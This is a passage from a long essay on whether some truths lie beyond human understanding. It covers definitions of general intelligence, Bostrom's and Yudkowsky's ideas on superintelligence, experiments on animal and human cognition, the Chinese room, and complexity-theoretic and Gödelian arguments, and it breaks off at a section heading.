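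### Three senses of "general"

Some of the disagreement comes from using "general" in at least three senses:

- able to do many different tasks
- able to learn any task that humans can learn
- able to learn any computable task

People could still do many different tasks, such as cooking, arguing and proving theorems, even if there were truths they could never grasp.

The standard of being able to learn any task that humans can learn would also still be usable, but mainly as a target for machines. Humanity as a whole meets it by definition, though perhaps no individual does, since very few people could do research in quantum physics. A machine that met it might still have every limit that humans have. Chollet uses "generality" in roughly this sense, and says that it is general only "in a limited sense" because it takes human experience as its frame of reference.

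It is harder to say whether people could still learn any computable task. In practice, neither people nor anything else can, because some computations would take longer than the universe will last. With unlimited time and memory, a person could carry out any computation by following rules, even if human understanding had a ceiling. But if learning a task means seeing why the method works, a hard limit on understanding would mean that people could not learn every computable task.

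Chollet also describes a standard between the last two, the ability to handle any task that is practical in our universe. He says that if human intelligence met this standard, researchers could in principle finish the field of AI by working out how the brain does it. There is no such final answer if human intelligence is instead a broad collection of abilities suited to human life.

Yampolskiy's standard is stricter than the one based on human tasks. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything another agent can. People fail this test because they can't learn to do some things that programs can, such as estimating a speaker's face from a voice recording or recovering passwords from the sound of typing. He counts only what people can do without computers, but people wrote these programs and can understand why different keys make slightly different sounds. His examples are good evidence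 that human skills have limits, but not much evidence about what people can grasp.

He also argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, since an agent that can learn anything must be able to exceed people. He thinks this settles the debate about how quickly AI would move from one to the other. But an agent that could learn everything might need a thousand years to do it, and we cannot work out from a definition how long it would take.

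### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran 10,000 times as fast, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, roughly as humans are cleverer than other animals.

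Bostrom supports the idea of quality superintelligence with examples of people who lack one particular ability, such as recognising a simple tune, but whose minds work normally in most other respects. He infers that human talents depend on specialised circuits in the brain as well as on its overall power. There may therefore be talents that no human has the circuits for. A mind with such talents might solve problems that, in practice, no number of fast human-like minds could solve.

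If people's limits come from a lack of time or memory, a speed superintelligence might overcome them. If they come from the way people form concepts, as McGinn believes, only a quality superintelligence might, since speed and collective superintelligences could simply be faster or more numerous human minds.

The best objection is that people can lack a talent without lacking the related concepts. Someone who cannot recognise a tune can still study harmony, much as a blind neuroscientist can study colour vision. To show that a quality superintelligence would understand things that people cannot, Bostrom would need an example that no amount of explanation could make people understand. Deutsch would say there are none, because he thinks differences in quality are really differences in speed, memory and knowledge.

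Bostrom also says that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is equal. That may be true of what they can achieve, but it does not follow that they can understand the same things, since people who built a quality superintelligence would not grasp its thoughts just by building it.

### Yudkowsky's air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, focuses more on what people can foresee. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner, who cannot imagine all the moves it might make but can still be sure that it will not knock over the board.

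This weaker form does not require great intelligence. A program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by trying things they would not think of. But even a brilliant program may be unable to surprise anyone if the domain is small enough. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people do not, and uses them to find strategies that people would not recognise as good even if shown them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. This person might suggest cooling the house with river water, but would have no reason to expect the machine to work.

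The air conditioner compresses a vapour, which makes it hot. The vapour gives off heat outdoors and becomes a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening to a region of lower pressure, where it turns cold and absorbs heat from the room as it evaporates. According to the page on the strong form in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum, even somebody who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect the machine to cool a house unless they had learned how temperature depends on pressure and how electricity can drive a compressor.

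The same wiki page, *strong uncontainability*, notes that no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, since noughts and crosses offers nothing to exploit. The real world has many more rules that people may not know. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives human psychology as an example of a rich domain, and concludes that people may be unable to set a low upper limit on how well a strongly uncontainable agent could do.

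This is all plausible, and it matters to anyone who has to approve a machine's plan before the machine carries it out. But in Yudkowsky's example, nobody explains the air conditioner. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and a patient teacher could have taught them about pressure and heat. So the example illustrates a soft limit, and it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would know anything it could not teach humans.

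### Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility argument

Yampolskiy does think that some explanations would be beyond people. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI systems will make decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A completely accurate explanation of a large neural network's decision would have to include everything that contributed to it, which may mean billions of numbers.
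2. No person can follow an explanation of that size.
3. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, so it is not completely accurate.

He adds that even when a very intelligent system could explain a decision accurately, people would be unable to understand some of the explanations.

His 2021 paper suggests showing that a task is beyond people by estimating how fast a person can work and checking whether the task would take longer than 120 years, a generous human lifetime. At one number per second, reading a billion numbers would take about 32 years, and reading a trillion would take about 32,000, so no one could read every parameter of a trillion-parameter model in a lifetime.

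But people understand machines without examining every part. Engineers can explain how an air conditioner works without tracking any of the more than 10^19 molecules in each cubic centimetre of air. By Yampolskiy's standard, nobody understands an air conditioner, yet the engineers' explanation, though incomplete, is true and shows why the room gets cold.

He could reply that molecules are a lucky case. Their movements average out, so engineers need only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. The numbers in a neural network might not average out in the same way, in which case every short explanation of some decisions would leave out something important. That is possible, but we can't tell from the network's size whether it is true, since a small quantity of air has far more parts than any neural network.

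Even if it were true, people would fail to understand most such explanations only because of their length, as with an enormous phone directory. Yampolskiy also claims that people would fail to understand some explanations however a superintelligence put them. That is much closer to saying that people stand to a superintelligence as dogs stand to people. He predicts in the 2021 paper that AGI will discover laws of physics "far above our understanding". His examples there include programs that can predict a person's sex and age from a photograph of the retina. These examples show that machines can find patterns that people had not noticed, but not that people could not understand the patterns if someone pointed them out.

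## Whether the gap between animals and people could repeat above people

The comparison with dogs suggests that another mind could be as far above people as people are above dogs. How likely that is depends on what separates people from other animals. If people crossed a single threshold, such as learning to use symbols, there may be no second threshold above them. If they just have more of some ability, such as memory, another mind could have more still.

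### A difference in kind

Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong. They accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike. But they believe only people can think about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

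Penn and colleagues explain the gap between animals and people with the idea of a physical symbol system, which combines simple symbols into complex expressions and handles them according to their structure. Such a system can distinguish "Anna trusts Ben" from "Ben trusts Anna", which use the same words with the roles swapped. Penn and colleagues think the human brain approximates such a system much more closely than any animal's brain does, and that even language and culture cannot fully explain the difference.

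Some animals seem to grasp relations between relations. In one common test, an animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness.

We can measure variety by entropy. A display of n different pictures has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so 16 different pictures have 4 bits, two have 1 bit, and any number of identical pictures have none. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find 16 different pictures much easier than two.

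In 2001, Joël Fagot and colleagues tested two baboons and two people. All four learned to match displays of 16 pictures. When the sample display had only two pictures, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before if the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance if they were different. We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety, since two different pictures have only 1 bit of variety, which is harder to tell from zero than the 4 bits in 16 different pictures.

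The experiment shows how two baboons passed a test, but not what a baboon could learn with better teaching. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) points out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and suggests that the same experiences might help animals.

*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) uses 17 computer simulations to compare systems with and without the ability to represent relations between several things and match one set of relations to another. Such simulations can help identify what symbolic reasoning requires, but only experiments can show whether animals lack it.

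### A difference in amount

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that people simply have more capacity, meaning that their brains can store more information and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning in a given time. They make three predictions:

- Animals will have some success at every ability that other theorists consider uniquely human.
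- People will do better even at simple tests of learning and memory.
- Small increases in capacity will sometimes produce entirely new abilities.

The third prediction explains how a difference in amount could look like a difference in kind. The sequence ABAB repeats the pair AB, but a creature that can remember only three items at a time would never have the whole repetition in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that looks for the shortest program to produce a sequence, such as "repeat abb three times" for abbabbabb. Sequences of fewer than four or five items generally have no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. With a slightly larger memory, the same learner could discover rules.

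Animals also learn much more slowly than people. In one test, they have to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203 trials, and six-year-olds took 96.

This is good evidence for the second prediction, but capacity may not be the only cause, because children have also spent years playing with objects and hearing words like "different". Memory may also work differently in animals and people. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) discusses a model in which animals retain only a trace of what they have recently perceived. Because AB and BA leave similar traces, an animal may need hundreds of trials to tell them apart.

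In the closest thing to giving an animal a human education, a project trained a girl and a bonobo from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing that began when they were two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he could produce. He could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests to hand over two things at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that he could not keep enough items in mind. Penn and colleagues could say instead that he lacked a proper symbol system, and evidence from one bonobo cannot show which explanation is right.

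*Scaling the human niche* (2025) also treats human ability as part of a continuous scale. It argues that people have unusual cognitive capacity because they are large primates with about 86 billion neurons. However, it assumes that cognitive capacity is proportional to the number of neurons in the cortex, so its calculations cannot test this.

### Nested sequences in monkeys and crows

Recursion means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as in "the cat the dog chased ran". Some linguists, including Chomsky, have proposed that only people are capable of it. Researchers have tested whether animals can learn recursion, whereas Chomsky's prime-number maze was imaginary.

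Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, used pictures of brackets. Suppose that A, B and C are opening brackets, and a, b and c are the closing brackets that match them. The subjects learned to touch four brackets in the order A B b a, and another four in the order A C c a. They then saw B, b, C and c together for the first time, and got a reward or neutral feedback whatever order they chose. There were three main patterns:

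- nested, such as B C c b
- crossed, such as B C b c
- chained, such as B b C c

Only two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random touching would produce a nested order about 8 per cent of the time. The table also includes two crows that Liao, Brecht and colleagues trained in much the same way (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022).

| Group | Number recruited | Nested orders |
|---|---|---|
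| American adults | 10 | 93% |
| Tsimane' adults from Bolivia | 37 | 63% |
| American children aged 3 to 5 | 50 | 43% |
| Crows | 2 | 38% |
| Rhesus monkeys | 3 | 26% |

The monkeys chose 47 nested orders and 50 crossed ones. They had apparently learned that opening brackets come first, but not that the pairs should be nested. Ferrigno and colleagues then trained them on two more lists, which took about 1,800 trials each. In the next test, the monkeys chose 49 nested orders and only 19 crossed ones. Two of the three clearly preferred nesting to crossing, and the third mostly chained the pairs.

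As with Pennings's dog, an animal can do well without using the method that a person would. In this case, a monkey could follow a simple recipe:

1. Touch an opening bracket, because those came early in training.
2. Touch the other opening bracket, for the same reason.
3. Touch the closing bracket that always came straight after it in training.
4. Touch whatever is left.

This always gives a nested order. To rule it out, Ferrigno and colleagues tested the monkeys on 30 lists of brackets they had never seen. The monkeys chose nested orders 135 times and crossed orders 109 times. Most of the difference came from a monkey named Beyoncé, who chose the nested order in 34 of 50 cases. But even Beyoncé could have picked the closing bracket that looked most like the last one she touched, and then touched whatever was left.

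Three pairs of brackets are a harder test because, after A B C c, the animal has to choose b rather than a, so it must keep track of which opening bracket came second. Liao and colleagues found that their crows produced fully nested orders in 43 per cent of these trials, compared with less than 1 per cent expected from random pecking.

Random pecking is too easy a standard, though. A crow that touched the three opening brackets, matched the last one and then guessed between a and b would produce a nested order about half the time. In some trials the crows produced nested orders 65 per cent of the time, but Liao and colleagues concede that the birds may have learned the position of each bracket in those lists. In the trials where the learned positions conflicted, 31 per cent of the orders were nested, which alone does not rule out the simpler method.

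The psychologist Arnaud Rey raises another problem in Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*. The closing brackets had borders, so the birds could have learned that bordered pictures come last. Liao replies that a bird that had learned only this would produce as many crossed orders as nested ones, but the crows produced far fewer crossed ones. This answers Rey's point well, but the crows may have combined the border with other clues.

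So the evidence that these animals understand nesting is weak. In people, too, the ability to handle recursion is a matter of degree. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people practised sequences with up to three levels of nesting, but only about 40 per cent correctly handled the first sequence with four. Ferrigno and colleagues also found that children who could remember more digits nested the brackets more often. Memory explained about 17 per cent of the variation in nesting among the 25 children in that analysis, which gives modest support to Cantlon and Piantadosi.

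### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known evidence that an animal might have a better memory than people comes from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In one test, numerals flash up at scattered points on a touchscreen, and once they disappear the player has to touch their locations in ascending numerical order. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu did better than university students when five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second. If chimpanzees really had better memories than people, it would be hard to place both species on a single scale of capacity.

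But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees trained for a year, completing about 10,000 trials. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that with six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time and people 80 per cent. In a game of matching pairs of cards, chimpanzees struggle to track even four cards, while people can manage 12.

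Ayumu's performance is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. It is also an example of how easily we can mistake a lack of practice for a mental limit.

### What people can keep in mind

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that it has room for about four chunks, where a chunk is anything a person remembers as a single unit. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) mentions a rival view, that people divide a limited resource among the items they remember. On this view, the number of items has no fixed limit, but people remember each one less well as they add more.

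People can also relate only a limited number of things to one another at once. Suppose fertiliser adds 10 centimetres to a plant's growth in the sun but only 4 in the shade. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of the fertiliser depends on the light. If this 6-centimetre difference changes with how much water the plant gets, the interaction is three-way, and if the effect of water on that difference depends on the soil, it is four-way. With two options for each variable, a graph of a three-way interaction needs 8 bars, a four-way one 16, and a five-way one 32.

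In 2005, Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of this kind. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four interacting variables at once.

Nested sentences also become hard to follow. Most people have to read "the book the student the teacher praised borrowed vanished" several times before they see that the teacher praised the student, the student borrowed the book, and the book vanished. *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* reports that large language models given a short prompt did consistently better on nested sentences than people had in earlier experiments. But the human limit is a soft one, since people can still work such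 a sentence out on paper.

People can reason to some extent about four-dimensional space, where a hard limit seems more likely because they have only ever lived in three dimensions. In 2008, Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano found that, with enough practice in a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions, people could follow a winding corridor to its end and point back to where they had started. In 2009, Michael Ambinder and colleagues found that people in virtual reality could judge lengths and angles in four-dimensional space with little practice and no feedback.

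These people may have learned rules for combining what they saw on the screen, rather than picturing four dimensions as they picture three, and the tests measured only a few spatial skills. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that evolution has permanently limited human spatial reasoning to three dimensions.

### How chunking and notation get round these limits

Chunking lets people hold more information in the same few places in working memory. A student trained by K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase could repeat about seven digits at first, and 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a runner, so he remembered many groups of digits as race times. He could still repeat only about six letters, so practice had given him better chunks for numbers but not a larger working memory.

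Rules can make a sequence even shorter. In *The language of geometry*, adults, preschool children and Mundurukú people from the Amazon watched dots appear at the corners of an octagon and guessed the next position. They used symmetries and rotations to predict the sequence, which is much easier than remembering each position.

Notation stores information outside the head. The Pirahã of Brazil have no words for exact numbers above two. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes experiments in which they could match large sets of objects exactly while the objects were in view, but not from memory. This suggests that number words help people remember exact quantities.

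Notation can also replace a picture that nobody can form. Each corner of a square corresponds to a pair of digits: 00, 01, 10 or 11. An edge joins two corners if they differ in exactly one digit. A cube works the same way with three digits and a tesseract with four. A tesseract therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners, with four edges meeting at each. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

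But turning a relation into a chunk hides its parts, as Penn and colleagues note. People can treat speed as a single quantity when they compare two cars, but they have to unpack it into distance divided by time to see why doubling both the distance and the time leaves the speed unchanged. If people could follow an explanation only by keeping ten quantities separate in their minds, chunking might not help.

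Notation can likewise give people an answer without an explanation. A five-way interaction is a sum of 32 numbers, half of them with minus signs. Anyone can calculate it, and a statistician can study it by holding one variable fixed at a time, but she may still not grasp how all five variables work together. People might always be in this position with some truths, but working-memory experiments don't identify any, because participants get little time or help.

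### One threshold or a continuing scale

Optimists such as Deutsch and Dennett would prefer a single threshold, between animals and people, with no further one above us. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes how people began to store information outside the brain, for example in art. This made their surroundings richer in symbols, which favoured people who were good at using them. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities rather than from individual brainpower. If that is right, even a much cleverer individual might have little advantage over a large community with libraries and computers.

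Cantlon and Piantadosi's own appeal to computer science also gives some support to this view. They cite a theorem that a computer whose memory grows extremely slowly with the length of its input can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states could recognise. Those patterns do not include nesting of unlimited depth. Another theorem is that computers can solve more problems if their memory is allowed to grow faster.

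A brain's memory does not grow with its input, so neither a monkey nor a person could handle unlimited nesting unaided, though a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could. By this measure, the biggest step is being able to use external memory, and after that a larger brain would mainly reduce the amount of paper needed. However, the theorems are about recognising patterns, not understanding them.

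The bonobo had symbols from infancy but got much less out of them than the child did, which is evidence against the view that symbols alone make the difference. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" get better at comparing relations, but they do not go on to learn mathematics. A mind apparently needs a certain capacity before it can benefit much from symbols. A mind with more capacity than ours might therefore use a notation that no human could learn.

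The apparent jump may also be partly an accident of history. Suddendorf (2008) argues that the gap looks so wide only because all of our closest relatives have died out. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of smaller steps, and humans would look less like the end of the series. Even Penn and colleagues treat approximating a symbol system as a matter of degree, so their account allows for a mind that does so more closely than ours.

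Cantlon and Piantadosi believe that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. That is very likely true of people working in their heads. But a mind with more capacity would not necessarily be as far above people as people are above dogs. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, the important change comes when memory reaches four or five items, because that is when a learner can start to find patterns. They do not report a second such change at 10 items or 100.

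## Whether being able to compute anything means being able to understand it

Deutsch's case that people can understand anything explicable depends partly on what they can compute. With its steps spelled out, that part of the case runs:

1. Every mind is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any physical system.
2. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can do whatever a universal computer does.
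3. So a person can carry out the thinking of any other mind, such as an alien's.
4. So a person can understand whatever any other mind understands.

Deutsch proposed a precise version of the first premise in 1985. Nobody has proved it, but no known physical process contradicts it. The second premise is true almost by definition, because Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by hand. The main problem is the step from 3 to 4.

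### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined running a program without understanding what it was about. He is locked in a room with a rulebook in English, and he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his replies look like those of a native speaker. The people outside may be asking about a story and getting sensible answers, but Searle doesn't know that the characters have anything to do with a story.

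Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and the characters would still mean nothing to him. Defenders of the reply say his head would then hold two minds, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese.

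The systems reply may support the idea that a computer can understand something, but it does not support step 4. Suppose the rulebook is a program that reproduces the mind of an alien who has a theory deeper than quantum mechanics. If the systems reply is right, something in the room understands the theory, but it isn't the person with the pencil. The person could ask the simulated alien to explain the theory in English, but mysterians doubt that any teacher could make the person understand it.

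The contents of the rulebook matter too. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, supposes that nobody needs to exchange more than 10^20 bits with someone to decide that they are conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation, with a suitable reply to each remark. The table would contain nothing resembling thinking, and it would be too large to fit in the observable universe. Some of Searle's critics argue that a rulebook small enough to exist would have to contain representations of concepts and methods of reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but does not commit to it. If the critics are right, a person could perhaps learn the concepts by studying the rulebook, as a programmer works out what someone else's code is for, but merely obeying it would not be enough.

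Deutsch's idea of a brain implant is a better answer, because the implant's results would go into the person's own thoughts instead of onto paper. But then step 4 no longer follows from what people can do with a pencil, and it remains doubtful whether the person would have the same mind after getting the implant.

### Time and memory

Step 2 also assumes unlimited time. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try every setting of 100 on-off switches. There are 2^100 settings, or about 1.27 × 10^30. Trying a billion a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need about 40 million years, and adding 20 switches would cancel out the improvement.

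Computer scientists care about how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Here is how long two methods take at a billion steps a second, where one needs n² steps and the other 2^n:

| Size of problem, n | n² steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Deutsch replies that people can add speed and memory, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks an alien's faster brain would put its ideas beyond us. If a computation would outlast the universe, the alien couldn't finish it either. So these limits don't show that aliens would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But adding memory never makes anyone a universal computer in the strict sense, because that requires unlimited memory.

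Paper may also be a poor substitute for memory in the head. In a footnote, Aaronson asks why we should allow an "unaided" person a pencil but not a computer, and mentions that Andrew Drucker found a way to use a collection of stock photographs to extend the memory available for mental arithmetic. Such tricks could help a person get through a longer calculation, but their use in understanding an explanation depends on whether the person can bring the stored pieces together in one thought.

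Sometimes understanding makes a long computation unnecessary. Suppose someone tries to put 11 pigeons into 10 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. There are 10^11 ways to assign the pigeons to holes, and a program that tried them all would find that every one fails. A person can see at once that there are too many pigeons. Aaronson reports that large classes of algorithms provably need exponential time to establish facts like this one, but that nobody has shown that a cleverer program couldn't detect the pattern too. So the number of steps in one method doesn't measure how hard something is to understand.

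### What it takes to know an answer

Aaronson also argues that efficiency affects what counts as knowing. When he was writing, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the next prime after it" picks out exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that is certain to find it. Yet nobody would accept that this next prime was "known", or that describing it had broken the record. Aaronson's explanation is that there is a fast way to write out the digits of 2^k − 1 for any k, but no known method for finding the next prime has been proved fast.

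He takes another example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, perhaps by working out (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying, but nobody has found one for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer.

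This is a good reason to deny that people already know whatever they could in principle compute, but we can infer little from it about understanding. Children can multiply quickly with a method they could not justify, and a student who needs a year to follow a proof may eventually understand it very well.

Complexity theory also suggests how another mind might help. In 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how long a machine would need to find a proof. If a proof takes 1,000 bits to write down, a computer could search through all 2^1000 possible strings, but by the time it finished, the universe would contain only black holes and radiation. Checking a proof is quick, because each line has to follow from earlier ones by a simple rule. Most complexity theorists believe that many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. This conjecture, called P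 ≠ NP, has not been proved. If it is true, an alien could give people proofs that they would never have found, and people could check them even if they didn't understand them.

### Truths with no short account

An explanation is more than a correct list of facts. It usually accounts for many facts with a few principles, as Newton's laws account for huge tables of planetary positions. If understanding requires this kind of compression, a truth with no short explanation may be impossible to understand.

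Kolmogorov complexity, the measure that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments, makes the idea of a short account precise. The complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of pi have a low complexity, because a short program can generate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly does not, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−10) − 1 programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than n. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can therefore be shortened by more than 10 bits.

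But strings like these are no easier for an alien. Suppose the aliens have a programming language that suits their concepts so well that they can describe something in 1,000 bits, while the obvious human description is far longer. People can write an interpreter, a program that runs alien programs on a human computer. If the interpreter is c bits long, people can describe anything the aliens can with at most c extra bits:

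K_human(x) ≤ K_alien(x) + c

The number c is the same for every string x, so nobody can have an unlimited advantage in finding short descriptions. This limit is probably the best mathematical support for Deutsch's view. However, c could be enormous, since the interpreter might have to include everything the aliens were taught. A person who ran the interpreter line by line would also be in the same position as the man in Searle's room, who follows the rules without understanding Chinese.

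A short program is not always an explanation, either. Aaronson points out that Kolmogorov complexity ignores the time and memory a program needs. A short program can go through every possible proof, in order of length, until it finds one that settles some famous conjecture. If such a proof exists, the program will print the correct verdict, but reading the program would not help anyone see why the verdict is correct.

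### How a stronger theory can shorten a proof

Whether a truth has a short proof may depend on the principles a mathematician starts from. Gödel announced a theorem about this in 1936. A self-referring sentence gives the basic idea. Let S be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic, and consider:

*This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than a trillion symbols.*

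If the sentence had a proof in S of fewer than a trillion symbols, it would be false, and S would have proved a falsehood that a simple check could expose. So it has no such proof, and is therefore true. A mathematician who uses only S can still prove it by checking that no string of fewer than a trillion symbols is a proof of it. But because the sentence is true, any proof of it in S must contain at least a trillion symbols. If she adds the axiom that S is consistent, she can instead write out the argument in this paragraph in full, in a small fraction of the space. Replacing a trillion with a far larger number makes every proof in S correspondingly longer but hardly changes the proof in the stronger system.

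Gödel's result is more general. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of some length L in the stronger system but no proof as short as f(L) in the weaker one. In 1987 the logician George Boolos gave a less artificial example, an inference about a fast-growing function. Someone who can reason about sets of numbers can prove it in about a page. A proof without such reasoning would have more symbols than the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, in which each two is the exponent of the one below.

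This is about as close as mathematics comes to a dog's inability to understand calculus. A mind limited to S could understand every word of a theorem but never live long enough to read a proof of it, while a mind with one more principle could read one easily.

Deutsch answers that people can create the new principle. He argues that what looks hopelessly complicated at one level is often simple at a higher one. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer made of dominoes tests whether 641 is prime and one domino never falls. An observer could explain this by tracing every other domino, but a better explanation is that 641 is prime.

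This answer works well when people have the higher-level idea or can invent it, as in Boolos's case and with the consistency of S. But the stronger system also has true sentences whose proofs are enormously long, so the need for new principles never ends. Gödel's theorem does not guarantee that people can always find the next principle, or would recognise it if an alien told them, but it also gives no reason to think that they will fail.

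### Irreducible computations and bigger brains

Some processes may have no higher-level description that would let anyone predict their outcome. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to work through it step by step.

Consider an endless row of white squares with a single black one. At every step, all the squares change colour according to the same rule. Here are two possible rules:

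- A square turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Otherwise, it turns white.
- A square copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour were both white. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour.

The first rule allows shortcuts. We can prove, without drawing the rows in between, that after 1,024 steps exactly two squares are black, each 1,024 places from the start. The second rule, which Wolfram calls Rule 30, looks no more complicated, but its middle square goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on with no apparent pattern. Nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting this sequence, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

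In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram asks what a mind with many more neurons could do about computationally irreducible processes, whose outcomes can't be found without working through every step. He thinks almost any system above a low threshold of complexity can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other's, so a bigger brain could not skip these steps either. Brains instead look for "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let them predict something useful without simulating every detail. He believes every irreducible system contains infinitely many of these pockets, and he regards scientific progress as the discovery of more of them.

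A bigger brain could therefore keep track of more regularities. Wolfram estimates that human languages have around 30,000 common words, and suggests that a bigger brain might use many more, with single words for things humans need a phrase to say. It might also follow more deeply nested sentences, spot analogies between distant fields, and climb further up a "tower" of abstractions, each built on the one below. He says it could probably give people a rough version of its thoughts, but that people might be like a dog that listens to a conversation about philosophy and recognises only "sit" and "fetch".

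He is less sure whether people could learn these abstractions, and suspects that some require only education and others a more capable brain. His experience designing programming languages mostly suggests that education is enough. Users of his software usually take months or years to get used to functions that operate on other functions, and they seem to manage only one level of abstraction at a time. Yet ideas that looked obscure four decades ago now seem much more familiar. He also finds that most higher abstractions do not feel different in structure once he understands them. One exception was his discovery that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, which contradicted what he had always assumed. But he suspects that combinators, a century-old notation that builds all of computation from a few extremely abstract operations, are beyond any brain-like system, however large.

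Wolfram offers this as speculation, and his examples don't show whether slow learners have reached a limit or need more practice. His account still distinguishes irreducible processes from those with regularities to find. If a process is truly irreducible, its outcome has no short explanation, so an alien's only advantage would be speed. An alien could be far ahead of us only where there are regularities. Deutsch's answer applies there too, since people can look for the same regularities, and the dispute is again about whether they could grasp them all.

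### Charlesworth's theorem about understanding oneself

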